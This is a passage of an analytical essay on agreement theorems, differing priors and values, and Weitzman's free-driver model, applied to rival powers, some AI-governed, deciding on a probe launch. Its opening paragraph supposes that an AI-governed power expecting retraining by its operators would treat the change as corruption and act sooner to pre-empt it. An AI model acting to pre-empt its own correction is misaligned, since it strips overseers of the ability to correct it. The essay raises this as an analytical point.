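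Expecting its values to change makes waiting attractive to a power only if it also trusts the change, as London and Mohseni's first assumption requires. An AI-governed power that expected its operators to retrain it, or a government that expected its successors to abandon its ideals, would see the later values as a corruption of its present ones and would have a reason to launch sooner, while it still wanted to.

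If five powers all value the launch at +1 today, those that doubt their values and trust reflection will wait, but a single power that is certain of its values will launch. It can be certain without having better values than the others or having thought about them for longer.

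## What the agreement theorems prove and what they leave open

Besides waiting and reflecting, a power can improve its judgment by listening to the other powers. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two rational actors who start from the same probabilities must hold identical opinions if those opinions are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on. This is true even if neither knows the other's evidence. Among powers that met these conditions, any remaining dispute over a launch would have to be about values.

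### Aumann's theorem

The theorem makes four assumptions about the actors:

1. They have a common prior, so before getting any evidence they give every possible state of the world the same probability.
2. Each actor's evidence rules out some states and leaves the rest, and everyone knows what evidence each actor would get in each state.
3. Each actor updates by conditioning, which means dropping the states that its evidence rules out and scaling up the probabilities of the others in proportion.
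4. Their posteriors for the event in question are common knowledge. Everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end.

The last assumption is stronger than it sounds. Suppose the world is in one of four equally likely states, and a launch would go well in states 1 and 4. Power X can tell only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two. Power Y can tell only whether the state is 4. If the state is 1, X knows that it is 1 or 2 and gives the launch a 1/2 chance of going well, while Y knows that it is 1, 2 or 3 and gives the launch a 1/3 chance.

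Each power can work out the other's figure. X knows that the state isn't 4, so Y must be at 1/3. Y knows that X would be at 1/2 whichever pair it had seen. They still disagree because the figures are not common knowledge. As far as Y can tell, the state might be 3. If it were, X would think that the state might be 4 and that Y might therefore be certain of success. So Y doesn't know that X knows Y's figure.

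Suppose the powers now announce their figures in turn. X announces 1/2, and Y learns nothing from this. Y announces 1/3, which rules out state 4, because Y would have announced 1 in that state. X then announces 1/2 again. If X had seen the pair 3 and 4, it would now know that the state was 3 and would have announced 0. Y therefore concludes that the state is 1 or 2 and changes its figure to 1/2, so the powers agree.

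The proof of the theorem is short. Let C be the set of states that are still possible given only what is common knowledge. X's evidence divides C into pieces, D₁, D₂ and so on. No piece can lie partly outside C, or X could be in C without knowing it, and then C would not be common knowledge. X's posterior for the event H is also common knowledge, so it has the same value, q, on every piece. The probability of H in the whole of C is the average over the pieces, weighted by their probabilities:

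P(H | C) = [q·P(D₁) + q·P(D₂) + …] / [P(D₁) + P(D₂) + …] = q

Y's evidence divides C differently, but the same argument applies, so Y's posterior also equals P(H | C). Because the two share a prior, P(H | C) is the same for both, and their posteriors are equal.

Leifer and Duarte (2022), in *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, argue that the proof depends only on this structure and on the rule for conditioning. They extend it to actors who describe their uncertainty with quantum states or other generalisations of probability theory. The proof does not assume honesty or goodwill. These matter only because opinions normally become common knowledge through conversation, and powers with different aims may have reasons to misreport their opinions.

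### How long agreement takes

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that exchanges like the one between X and Y always end in agreement if the number of states is finite. The parties learn from an announcement by ruling out states, and because there are finitely many, a full round must eventually pass in which nobody learns anything. After that, nobody will learn anything from later rounds either. The figures are then common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

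Such an exchange may look hopeless until just before it ends. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis could construct an example, for any number of rounds, in which both actors repeat the same conflicting figures until they suddenly agree. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows that any finite series of opinions could be the start of a rational exchange between actors with a common prior, unless one actor claims certainty and the other fails to agree at once. In one of its examples, two actors agree on a probability of 1/4 for four announcements and then both jump to 3/4. A record of failed talks between two powers therefore does not prove that they have different priors or that either is irrational.

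A pattern across many talks would be stronger evidence. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson imagines that Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050 and Alice tells him that she gives them 90%. If they have a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next figure to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, but she should not be able to predict that it will be lower than hers. Cowen and Hanson (2004) point out in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that real people usually can predict this. If a power can reliably predict, on every question, whether its rival's estimate will stay above or below its own, at least one of the theorem's assumptions has failed, though the pattern alone doesn't show which.

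Aaronson also asked whether agreement might simply take too long. He had expected this to explain why people disagree, but he found that two actors need only about

1 / (δε²)

messages to come within ε of each other with probability 1 − δ. To get within 10 percentage points with 90% probability, they need on the order of 1,000 messages, ignoring a constant factor. The number does not depend on how much the actors know, and each message can be as short as two bits. The bound for larger groups depends on who talks to whom. Five powers that all talked directly to one another would need about 5,000 messages for the same precision. If each could send messages only to the next one in a ring, the bound would rise to about 80,000, which is still very little for AI systems.

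Computation is a bigger obstacle. A perfect Bayesian has to track every possible state of the world, and there are 2ⁿ states if each takes n bits to describe. Aaronson found a procedure that lets actors with limited computing power imitate perfect Bayesians so well that nobody could tell the difference from their messages and knowledge. Its running time doesn't depend on n, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion at the same precision, so no computer could run it. Aaronson expected that others could improve the procedure, and actors may be able to agree without imitating Bayesians so closely.

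### Agreement without the facts

Aaronson's bounds are low partly because the actors only have to agree with each other, which they can do without being right or pooling their evidence.

Mossel and Tamuz (2014), in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, give an example that can be adapted to a launch. Suppose the probes will malfunction if exactly one of two software changes has been made, and each change has an independent 50% chance of having been made. One power knows whether the first change was made, and another knows whether the second was. Each announces that the risk of a malfunction is 50%. Since each would announce this whether or not its change had been made, neither learns anything. They agree immediately and permanently, although they could have found out whether the probes would malfunction by telling each other what they knew.

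Such cases are exceptional. In the 1982 model, the priors that would produce them have probability zero, and the actors normally reach the fully informed figure in one round. Mossel and Tamuz also describe a condition that rules out such cases when a step is simply good or bad, which is that the actors' pieces of evidence are independent of one another once the truth is fixed. Actors who agree on a probability then have the one they would get by pooling all their evidence. The standard model of the unilateralist's curse meets this condition because its errors are independent. Powers that rely on the same satellites or scientific literature would not meet it.

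Agreement on an action is weaker evidence than agreement on a probability. In another of Mossel and Tamuz's examples, a "Senate" of 100 actors pools its evidence and announces only its verdict. Everyone else sensibly follows the verdict, because no single outsider's evidence could outweigh it. Adding a million more actors would not make the decision more reliable, since their evidence would never affect it.

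### Relaxing the assumptions

Later theorems weaken most of Aumann's assumptions. Real powers seldom have common knowledge of anything, because a message may be garbled or a translation wrong. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) discusses a substitute called common p-belief, from the work of Dov Monderer, Dov Samet and Zvika Neeman. Actors have common p-belief in something if each gives it a probability of at least p, each gives a probability of at least p that everyone does so, and so on. If actors with a common prior have common p-belief about their posteriors, the posteriors can differ by at most 1 − p. At p = 0.95, two powers could differ by at most five percentage points, and at p = 1 the result is Aumann's theorem. Pacuit and Yang extend this to many other ways of representing belief, including ones without numerical probabilities.

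Cowen and Hanson list further relaxations. Two actors' estimates must still match if it is common knowledge that one is at least as high as the other, even if neither actor knows the other's exact figure. In a larger group, it is enough for it to be common knowledge whose estimate is the highest. In the standard model of the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic power launches because it doesn't know that it is the most optimistic. If it were common knowledge which power was the most optimistic, powers with a common prior would have to have equal estimates.

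The theorem also holds for actors with biases, as long as some part of each actor can correct for them. Cowen and Hanson compare such an actor to a company whose staff are often irrational but whose chief executive treats their reports as raw data and adjusts them before making any public statement. An AI-governed power might fit this description better than most people do. But the theorem does not hold if the actors have different priors.

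### Whether rational actors must share a prior

Aumann defended the common prior by arguing that rational actors with the same information should have the same beliefs, so any difference in their beliefs must come from a difference in what they have learned. Cowen and Hanson give the example of two jurors who have heard the same evidence. It would be disturbing, they argue, if the jurors' honest opinions depended on personal traits unrelated to the crime.

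Stephen Morris and Faruk Gul questioned the assumption that everyone has the same prior. Morris asked in 1995 why economists insist on it when they let people's tastes differ freely. The rules of Bayesian reasoning restrict how an actor changes its probabilities, but they don't determine which probabilities it starts with. Gul objected in 1998 that the prior is often a fiction. No one ever had a full set of probabilities before seeing any evidence, so theorists reconstruct the prior from later beliefs, and it is unclear why different people's reconstructed priors should match.

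Cowen and Hanson reply that this tolerance is hard to limit. Evidence almost never settles a question completely, so if every prior is rational, almost every belief is rational too. Most people think some beliefs are irrational, so they must think some priors are too. People also expect a person to keep the same prior from one day to the next and to change opinions only in response to evidence.

Aaronson makes another argument, based on where priors come from. If two people's priors differ because of some influence, such as their friends or their kindergarten teachers, then they had the same prior before that influence. The influence was therefore a kind of evidence, and they could tell each other about it. This argument doesn't cover differences present from conception. But a person can hardly think that such a difference makes their own prior more accurate if, for all anyone knows, the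 two priors could have been "switched by accident" at birth.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, made this argument precise. He gives each actor a "pre-prior", which covers both the state of the world and how the actors came to have their priors. He then requires the two to fit together:

pre-prior probability of E, given that I received prior p = p(E)

Suppose a developer tosses a coin to choose between two ways of training an AI system. Heads produces a system with a prior of 70% that the probes are reliable, and tails produces one with a prior of 40%. By Hanson's condition, the system must believe that the probes are 70% likely to be reliable if the coin landed heads and 40% likely if it landed tails. But the toss gives no evidence about the probes, so the condition can hold only if both ways of training produce the same prior.

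Hanson describes two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. If either thinks that nature was just as likely to have swapped their priors, whatever the size of the universe, then their priors about its size must be the same. To keep disagreeing, an astronomer has to believe that the process behind her own prior was better at tracking the truth. Ordinary genetics gives her no reason to believe this, since siblings get their genes through the same random process.

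Hanson's condition is very demanding because it requires an actor to regard any prior that it might have had as correct in the circumstances that would have produced it. An AI system built by a careful developer would violate this condition if it thought, sensibly, that a careless developer would have given it false, absurd beliefs. A defender of differing priors can add that every prior has some cause, and that an actor that gave up every belief with an arbitrary origin would have nothing left to reason with. These replies work best when one origin is plainly worse than another, and are much less effective when two powers each admit that the other's developers were as careful as their own.

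Cowen and Hanson suspect that most people avoid this admission. People tend to think they reason better than others, and in a survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Yet people readily criticise this sort of bias elsewhere, such as in a school administrator who picks his own son for an award. Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, meaning that people break standards they apply to everyone else, usually without noticing. A power would be doing the same if it dismissed its rivals' forecasts by claiming, without test results, that its own AI was better.

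### Priors shaped by different training

Two AI systems may disagree because their developers trained them on different data. This is mostly a difference in evidence, even if neither system can list what it has learned, and the developers could reduce it by sharing the data. But training also depends on things that carry no information about the world, such as the network's random starting values and the order of the training examples. Differences that arise from these are like the result of the coin toss. Even two copies of one model can come to disagree after further training, because training does not follow the Bayesian rule for learning from evidence.

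AI developers can do something about arbitrary differences that people can't. They can repeat a training run with new random numbers to see which opinions change, whereas nobody can be born again with different genes. Cowen and Hanson argue that an actor that doesn't know which of its possible frames of mind is the most reliable should average over many of them. A power could come close to doing this by training a hundred versions of its forecasting system and averaging their answers. If its rivals did the same, much of the arbitrary difference between them would disappear. Making the priors similar would help even if they weren't identical, because the economist Ziv Hellman has shown that actors whose priors are close must also have close posteriors once these posteriors are common knowledge.

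Averaging would remove only some of the difference. Developers choose what to reward, and a developer that rewarded bold plans might get a hundred systems that are all optimistic. In principle the powers could find out which training methods are best by testing every system on questions with known answers, and everyone should then give more weight to systems with better records. But no system has a record of predicting how self-replicating probes behave over a million years. A power would have to infer how well its system judges the probes from how well it judges other things, and the powers could disagree about that inference too.

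### Why a prior is neither an error nor a value

When estimates differ only because of random errors, each power can use its rivals' readings to correct its own. A difference in priors can't be corrected this way. If one power starts at 80% and another at 20%, and both know that this is the only difference between them, each learns something about its rival from the other's figure but nothing about the probes. Neither has a reason to change its estimate, unless an argument like Hanson's convinces it that its starting point was arbitrary. In this respect, a difference in priors resembles a value offset.

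Evidence about the probes can still reduce the difference. Suppose the two powers start at 80% and 20% that the probes are reliable, and that reliable probes are twice as likely as unreliable ones to pass each of a series of independent tests. After five passes the powers are at 99% and 89%, and after ten they are both above 99%. No number of tests would reduce a difference in what the two powers wanted in this way. The difference in priors matters most when there are few tests, as there are for the distant future.

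An outsider who saw only the powers' choices could not always tell their priors from their values. The power described earlier gives a launch a 40% chance of going well and values success at +2 and failure at −1, so its expected value for the launch is +0.2. A power that gave the launch a 50% chance and valued success at +1.6 and failure at −1.2 would get the same result. As Cowen and Hanson note, any actor's choices also fit any other prior if its utilities in each state are changed to match. Some theorists conclude that a prior is as much a matter of taste as a utility function. Hanson, in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, replies that people mean different things when they call an event unlikely and when they say they care less about what happens if it occurs. This seems right, and a power could usually say which it meant, but its rivals would have to decide whether to believe it.

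Differing priors also complicate the full-information test for a difference in values. If rational priors can differ, there may be no single best set of probabilities. The test then needs a further step of giving both powers the same probabilities, whatever these are, and seeing whether they still disagree.

### Agreeing on the odds and wanting different things

Even powers that meet all of Aumann's conditions can still be strongly opposed, because the theorem concerns probabilities, not utilities. Suppose two powers agree that a launch has a 70% chance of settling the galaxies. One wants them settled and values success at +1 and failure at −1, so the launch has an expected value of +0.4 for it. The other wants them left alone and values success at −1 and failure at zero, so its expected value is −0.7. If new evidence convinced both that the chance was 95%, their expected values would move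 further apart, to +0.9 and −0.95.

The powers may fail to notice this if they discuss whether the launch "would be good". The theorem covers any claim whose truth in each state of the world is the same for everyone. This includes claims about the common component V, so powers with a common prior can't openly disagree about its expected value. But V + b is a different quantity for each power, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Cowen and Hanson say the theory can apply to morality too, but only for people who think moral questions have objectively correct answers.

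Some agreement theorems concern actions. In one by Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv, presented by Mossel and Tamuz, actors never state their opinions. Each actor repeatedly chooses whatever seems best at the time, sees its neighbours' choices, and learns from them. In the long run, every actor regards its neighbours' choices as at least as good as its own, so they all end up choosing the same action unless they are indifferent between options.

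The proof relies on imitation. An actor can copy what its neighbour did last, so on average it must do at least as well in the next round as the neighbour did in this one. If all the actors are connected, directly or through others, this applies in both directions, and none can stay ahead. But the model assumes that all actors share one utility function, u(S, a), which depends on the state of the world and the action taken. Without that assumption, copying a neighbour's action would not get an actor its neighbour's utility. For example, a power that wants galaxies left untouched gains nothing by copying a launch that worked out well for a rival.

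This matters even when the powers' aims aren't opposed. In the earlier example of attitudes to risk, one power would launch at any chance of success above 44%, and another only above 70%. If they agreed that the chance was 60%, they could watch each other indefinitely and still act differently. Pacuit and Yang describe still more abstract versions of the theorem, which replace probabilities with decisions of any kind. These versions are similarly restricted to "like-minded" actors. If one such actor knows that another is at least as well informed and has made a certain decision, it makes the same decision.

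### Why private information alone gives no reason to trade

A well-known result that builds on Aumann's theorem allows the actors to have different utility functions. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) consider a grain trader who gets a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season and wonders whether to speculate on it. They prove that, under certain conditions, the trader won't find anyone to trade with.

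The traders must be risk-averse or risk-neutral, and they must already have made every exchange that would benefit some of them without harming the others. They may have different priors about the crop, but they must agree on how likely each report would be in each state of the crop. Each trader then gets private information. If it is common knowledge that a proposed trade is possible and acceptable to everyone, nobody expects to gain from it. If all the traders are strictly risk-averse, they don't trade.

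To see why, suppose some traders did expect to gain. Before the reports arrived, all the traders could have signed a contract to make this trade if these circumstances arose. That contract would have made some of them better off and nobody worse off, so a Pareto improvement would have remained after all.

Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the reasoning with a one-dollar bet, here between Ann and Ben. Ann wins if a claim is true, and Ben wins if it is false. One of five signals occurs, and neither of them can fully tell which.

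| Signal | Chance that it occurs and the claim is true | Chance that it occurs and the claim is false | What Ann can tell | What Ben can tell |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5% | 15% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose signal 3 occurs. Ann thinks the claim is two-thirds likely to be true, and Ben thinks it is two-thirds likely to be false, so naive bettors would both accept the bet. Ann might also consider what she can infer from Ben's acceptance. He would accept on signal 3 or signal 4, so his acceptance seems to give her no new information, and she would still bet.

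If Ann and Ben each work out what the other's acceptance implies, they should refuse the bet on every signal except 3. Ben would refuse on signal 1, when the claim is probably true. So if Ann had seen "1 or 2" and Ben accepted, the signal would have to be 2, which is bad for her, and she should refuse whenever she sees "1 or 2". She should also refuse on signal 5. Ben can work this out, so if he had seen "4 or 5" and Ann accepted, the signal would have to be 4, which is bad for him, and he should refuse as well. On signal 3 the odds are even, so anyone with the slightest dislike of risk would turn the bet down.

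Prices can still move when nobody trades. Milgrom and Stokey show that if markets reopen after the reports arrive, there is an equilibrium in which the change in relative prices reveals all the evidence that bears on the outcome. Suppose the powers could trade claims that pay out if the probes fail and claims that pay out if they work. If the failure claims doubled in price relative to the success claims, the traders' combined evidence would be twice as likely if the probes were going to fail as if they were going to work. The change would not depend on what the traders wanted or owned, so in this idealised market, powers with conflicting values could learn one another's evidence from prices without knowing one another's values.

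If powers interpret evidence in the same way, the theorem implies that private information alone gives them no reason to make a deal. They need a gain that was available before the information arrived. Differing values are a common source of such gains, because one power may care little about something that another badly wants. Powers that interpret evidence differently may also find deals that look good to all of them. But every result about trade assumes that each party can refuse, and the other side's willingness to accept puts a careful trader on guard. A launch doesn't need anyone else's acceptance, so a power considering one doesn't get that warning.

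## How the keenest power overrides the rest without any error

A power that did get such a warning might still launch against the wishes of all the others, because it may have made no mistake. Suppose the five powers have pooled their evidence and know exactly what a launch would do, so every error d is zero. The common component V is −1. Four powers have no offset and value the launch at −1, while the fifth has an offset of +1.5, values it at +0.5, and launches. If a unit of value means the same to each power, the other four lose 4 units in total and the fifth gains half a unit.

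### The free-driver model

Economists know this problem from solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the stratosphere. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, contrasts it with cutting emissions, which is expensive, so each country is tempted to free-ride on the others and the world cuts too little. Geoengineering is cheap enough that Weitzman thinks any determined country with a medium-sized economy could do it alone. He cites a rough estimate of $8 billion a year to offset the warming projected for this century. The danger is then too much cooling, because the country that wants the most, which Weitzman calls the free driver, can supply it for everyone.

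His model treats the intervention as costless and asks only how much of it there will be. Each nation has a preferred level, x. If the actual level is y, each of its citizens suffers a loss of

λ(y − x) if y is above x

(1 − λ)(x − y) if y is below x

λ is the loss for each unit of excess, and 1 − λ is the loss for each unit of shortfall. Weitzman assumes λ is more than one half because he thinks too much geoengineering is more dangerous than too little.

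Any nation can add to the level, and by assumption nobody can remove what another nation has added. Nations that find the level too low therefore keep raising it until it reaches the highest x, so only the free driver, the nation with that x, gets the level it wants.

Suppose five powers with equal populations can each build a sunshade in orbit, and their preferred levels of shade are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 10. If λ is 3/4, their losses at three possible levels are as follows.

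| Preferred level | Loss with no shade | Loss at level 2 | Loss at level 10 |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 5.5 | 5 | 21 |

The best level is 2, but the powers end up at 10, where their total loss is nearly four times what it would be with no sunshade. In other cases, as Weitzman notes, the free driver's favourite level may still be better for the world than nothing.

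### A vote that finds the best level

Weitzman's remedy is an assembly in which raising the level requires at least a share λ of the votes and lowering it requires only 1 − λ. He proves that a level minimises the world's total loss if and only if no other level can defeat it under this rule.

The reason is easiest to see by raising the level slightly. Each person who already has enough loses λ for each unit of the increase, and each person who wants more gains 1 − λ. If a share s of the population wants more, the increase is worthwhile when

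s(1 − λ) > (1 − s)λ

which simplifies to s > λ. The assembly's threshold for raising the level is thus exactly the point at which the gains begin to outweigh the losses.

In the example, four of the five powers would vote to raise the shade from 0 to 2. That is 80% of the votes, which is enough when λ is 3/4. Only three would vote to go higher, and 60% is too few. If the shade started at 10, the four powers that wanted less could bring it down, but only one would vote to go below 2, and 20% is less than the required quarter. The assembly therefore settles on 2 wherever it starts. When λ is 1/2, the rule is an ordinary majority vote and the middle voter's favourite wins, which is the median voter theorem.

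Weitzman (2018), in *Thinking about SG*, imagines a World Climate Assembly that would decide how much sulphur dioxide to inject each year, with votes perhaps in proportion to population. He chose a three-quarters majority "somewhat arbitrarily"; it fits a world in which each unit of excess does three times as much harm as a unit of shortfall. He says a two-thirds majority would fit if excess were twice as harmful, and four-fifths if it were four times as harmful.

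The rule has two practical advantages. The assembly needs to know only who wants more of the intervention and who wants less, so the power that wants a level of 10 gains nothing by claiming to want 100. And because the intervention is nearly free, the members don't first have to agree on who will pay for it, a question that tends to stall talks on emissions.

### What the theorem depends on

The theorem assumes that everyone has the same λ and loses the same amount for each unit of excess or shortfall. Weitzman calls this "a very strong assumption". Suppose the power that prefers a level of 10 faces famine, and each unit matters five times as much to it as to the others. The best level in the example is then 4, but the assembly still stops at 2, because it counts how many powers want more, not how badly they want it.

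Adding up the losses also requires a common scale. That may be reasonable for harvests or flood damage. Comparing one power's loss of an untouched sky with another's loss of a cooler summer is harder, and the powers would have a motive to exaggerate. Setting λ raises the same difficulty. Weitzman would ideally have the parties choose it at a constitutional convention, long before geoengineering became a real threat and before they knew which side they would be on.

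The vote must also be binding. Binding international votes have few precedents, and Weitzman admits that he has no good answer to why a country would join. In the example, the free driver, which wants 10, loses nothing without an assembly and loses 2 with one, so it has no reason to accept the level that the theorem identifies as best.

### Free driving in the laboratory

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested the model on 144 students at the University of Bologna. The students worked in teams of two, and teammates could discuss each decision by chat and had to agree on it. They played ten rounds in "economies" of two teams, then 15 rounds in economies of six teams. The main results come from the six-team rounds.

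In each round, every team chose how many units to produce, from 0 to 15, and the six amounts were added together. The ideal total was 2 for two of the teams in each economy, 6 for another two, and 10 for the other two. Each team started the round with 150 tokens, paid 4 for each unit it produced, and lost 10 for each unit by which the total missed its ideal. Because excess and shortfall were equally bad, the best total for the group was the middle ideal of 6.

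The design suits the question because it left almost no room for estimation errors. All the teams knew everyone's ideal point and exactly how any total would affect their earnings. The instructions never mentioned the climate, so opinions about geoengineering could not affect the results either.

The average total was 9.8, close to the 10 that theory predicted and far above 6. The teams with the highest ideal did 86% of the producing and earned about 65% more than the teams with the lowest. Together, the six teams earned 82% of the maximum, compared with the 75% they would have earned if nobody had produced anything.

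Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024), in *Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict*, repeated the test with 192 students at the University of Wyoming. They used individuals instead of teams, put them in groups of three with ideals of 2, 6 and 10, and reshuffled the groups every round so that nobody could build a reputation. The average total was 10.01, close to the predicted 10, but the keenest player supplied only 64% of it instead of the predicted 100%. The other two also produced some, although they would have earned more by producing nothing, and the keenest player made up the difference.

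In another version, only the largest contribution counted, which is closer to a launch, where one success is enough. The average level was 9.48, and the other players still spent tokens on about six units per round that had no effect on the outcome. Unequal budgets brought the average down slightly, to 9.15. In all these versions the group ended up well above 6.

### When powers can undo one another's work

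Weitzman set counteraction aside because he thought geoengineering would be difficult to reverse, but this may not be true of every intervention. A rival could release warming gases, find a way to remove the particles, or destroy a sunshade. Bostrom and colleagues mention that reversible initiatives might lead to a costly tug-of-war.

In the simplest model, counteraction restrains a free driver. *Strategic dimensions of solar geoengineering* (Heyen and Tavoni, 2024) describes a game by Parker and colleagues in which one country can cool the planet and another can cancel the cooling. The first country knows the second will respond and prefers doing nothing to having its work undone, so it never starts.

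The results are less encouraging when countries can choose how much to intervene. Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2019), in *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering*, found that two countries have no use for counteraction if they want similar amounts of cooling, while each escalates to offset the other if they want very different amounts. To avoid this contest, they may agree on a moratorium, but that can leave them worse off overall than letting the keener country choose the amount of cooling. In a model by Bas and Mahajan, a country can go to war for sole control of the climate.

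Abatayo and colleagues tested counteraction by letting teams in half of their economies produce negative amounts, down to −15. In theory, the keenest teams should each produce 15, the least keen should each produce −15, and the two in the middle should bring the total to 6. The group would reach the best possible total but waste so much effort that it would earn only 67% of the maximum.

The average total was indeed 5.97, but the groups earned only 34% of the maximum. The total varied widely. It was exactly 6 in just 4.4% of rounds, zero or less in about 23%, and 15 or more in about 16%. The groups lost 44% of the maximum to these misses and only 22% to wasted effort, which was less than theory predicted.

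Abatayo and colleagues suggest that the teams at the extremes held back to avoid an escalation, and that their restraint made the total unpredictable. The middle teams know what they have to offset if every team produces as much or as little as it can, but everyone has to guess once some teams moderate their efforts by unknown amounts. The swings became smaller with practice but never disappeared. They were much less serious when only two teams played, with a loss of 8% of the maximum.

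| Ideal total | Average earnings without counteraction | Average earnings with counteraction |
|--|--|--|
| 2 | 70 | 33 |
| 6 | 109 | 67 |
| 10 | 115 | 23 |

Even the teams that counteraction might have protected from the free drivers earned less than half as much as before. The whole group would have been far better off if nobody had produced anything.

The percentages are less certain than 90 rounds per condition would suggest, because those rounds came from only six economies, and rounds played by the same teams are not independent. However, Cherry and colleagues found the same pattern. In their groups with counteraction, the average total was again close to 6, and earnings were between 25% and 50% of the maximum, against predictions of 59% to 68%. They too had few independent groups, with two sessions for each condition.

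They also doubled everyone's budget, which doubled the most that each player could produce or cancel. The average total rose from 3.6 to 7.8, although in theory the extra efforts should have offset each other. The keenest players increased their production by more than half, while those with the lowest ideal hardly increased their counteraction. If powers behaved like these students, a general growth in capabilities would favour whoever wanted the most intervention.

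None of these games allowed the players to pay one another for restraint. Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues tried allowing such payments, and they had only a modest effect. The prospect of free driving can also influence other countries. Heyen and Tavoni describe a model by Millard-Ball in which a small island state threatens to cool the planet, and the others cut their emissions so that it will no longer want to do so. The threat works only if the side effects are bad enough to worry the others but not so bad that they think the island is bluffing. In an experiment reported in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2026), the availability of geoengineering generally increased cooperation.

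### How free driving differs from the curse

Free driving and the unilateralist's curse can look identical from outside. In both, the keenest power acts despite the others' objections and so decides the outcome. They can also be equally frequent. If V is −1 and the powers' offsets vary as their errors did in the original model, with a standard deviation of 1, at least one of five powers will want to launch 58% of the time, the same rate as in that model.

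| | Unilateralist's curse | Free driving |
|--|--|--|
| Who makes a mistake? | The power that acts | Nobody |
| Would the power regret acting? | Yes, if it learned the true value | Not unless others retaliated |
| Does more information help? | Yes | Not by itself |
| Do more actors make it worse? | Yes, even if they all want the same thing | Only if a newcomer is keener than everyone else |
| By whose standard is the result excessive? | Everyone's, including the actor's | The other powers', or that of a rule for weighing losses |

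A power under the curse has a selfish reason to listen to the other powers, because they may save it from a launch that it would regret. A free driver that already has accurate forecasts has no such reason. It might regret starting a contest, as the keenest teams in Bologna presumably did when their earnings fell from 115 to 23, but it would regret the retaliation, not the level it had aimed for.

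Better information helps against the curse but not against free driving, and research may even make free driving more likely by creating the technology it requires. Heyen and Tavoni describe a model in which two countries first decide whether to develop a cooling technology and then how much to use it. The country that wants less cooling may be willing to pay to prevent the technology's development, because it expects the other country to overuse it. A power may therefore oppose research because it expects the research to succeed, rather than out of ignorance or fear of knowledge.

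The effect of adding more powers also differs. Under the curse, adding fifteen powers with the same values to the original five raises the chance of a bad launch from 58% to 97%. With perfect information, fifteen newcomers that all opposed the launch would not affect whether it happened, but a single enthusiast could. Limiting the number of powers with access to a dangerous capability therefore always helps against the curse, but it helps against free driving only if it excludes the keenest power.

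The hardest difference to resolve is over what counts as too much. Under the curse, a launch at V = −1 is a mistake by every power's standard. Whether a free driver's level is excessive depends on how one weighs different powers' losses against each other. In the sunshade example, with λ at 3/4, the best level was 2. If shortfall were nine times as harmful as excess, as it might be for a defence against asteroids, λ would be 0.1 and the best level would be 10, so the free driver would benefit everyone on balance. A power that thought nobody should alter a shared sky without unanimous consent would consider any shade excessive. Better climate science could help the powers measure the harms, but not choose between these standards.

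Most real cases will involve both problems. Heyen and Tavoni describe a model by Manoussi and colleagues in which countries differ in how far they trust their predictions of side effects from geoengineering, and the more confident country uses more geoengineering. To the other country, this confidence looks just like a stronger desire for cooling.

Suppose that errors and offsets are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1. At V = −1, at least one of five powers then launches 75% of the time, and perfect information would lower this only to 58%. On average, the power with the highest judgment overestimates the launch by 0.82 and is also keener on it than a typical power, with an offset of +0.82. Correcting its forecast would therefore remove only half of the gap between its judgment and V.

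## What remains of each corrective procedure when values differ

Bostrom and colleagues designed their remedies to correct errors, which account for only half of that gap. Some of the remedies also stop the power most eager to act from deciding for everyone, whether its eagerness comes from its values or its estimates, but that power has the least reason to accept those remedies.

The table shows how often a launch with V = −1 would go ahead among five powers. In the middle column the powers differ only in their errors. In the last column they also have value offsets. Errors and offsets each have a standard deviation of 1.

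| Procedure | Errors only | Errors and value offsets |
|--|--|--|
| Each power acts on its own judgment | 58% | 75% |
| The powers pool their evidence, then each decides alone | 1% | 57% |
| A designated power decides for all | 16% | 24% |
| The powers hold a majority vote | 3% | 9% |
| The powers pool their evidence, then vote | 1% | 8% |

Pooling evidence almost completely solves the problem when powers share values, but it is the least effective procedure in the table when their values differ, because each power still decides alone and the one most eager to act still acts. A designated decider or a vote stops that power from deciding alone, which limits the effect of an extreme offset as well as an extreme error. But these figures assume that every power complies.

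### Sharing evidence

Pooling their readings shrinks the powers' errors and leaves their offsets as they were, which can lead to more restraint or less.

Suppose the pooled estimate of V is −1, which is correct. A power with an offset of +0.6 had read V as −0.2, so it valued the launch at +0.4 and was about to go ahead. After pooling, it values the launch at −0.4 and holds back. Another power, with an offset of +1.5, had read V as −1.8, so it valued the launch at −0.3 and was holding back. After pooling, it values the launch at +0.5 and goes ahead. When V is −1, pooling five readings raises the chance of launching from 69% to 87% for a power with an offset of +1.5.

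If the powers exchange overall verdicts and each adopts the average, they average their aims along with their errors, so a power that complies gives up part of what it wants. To correct only the errors, each power must subtract the effect of its own values from its verdict before reporting it.

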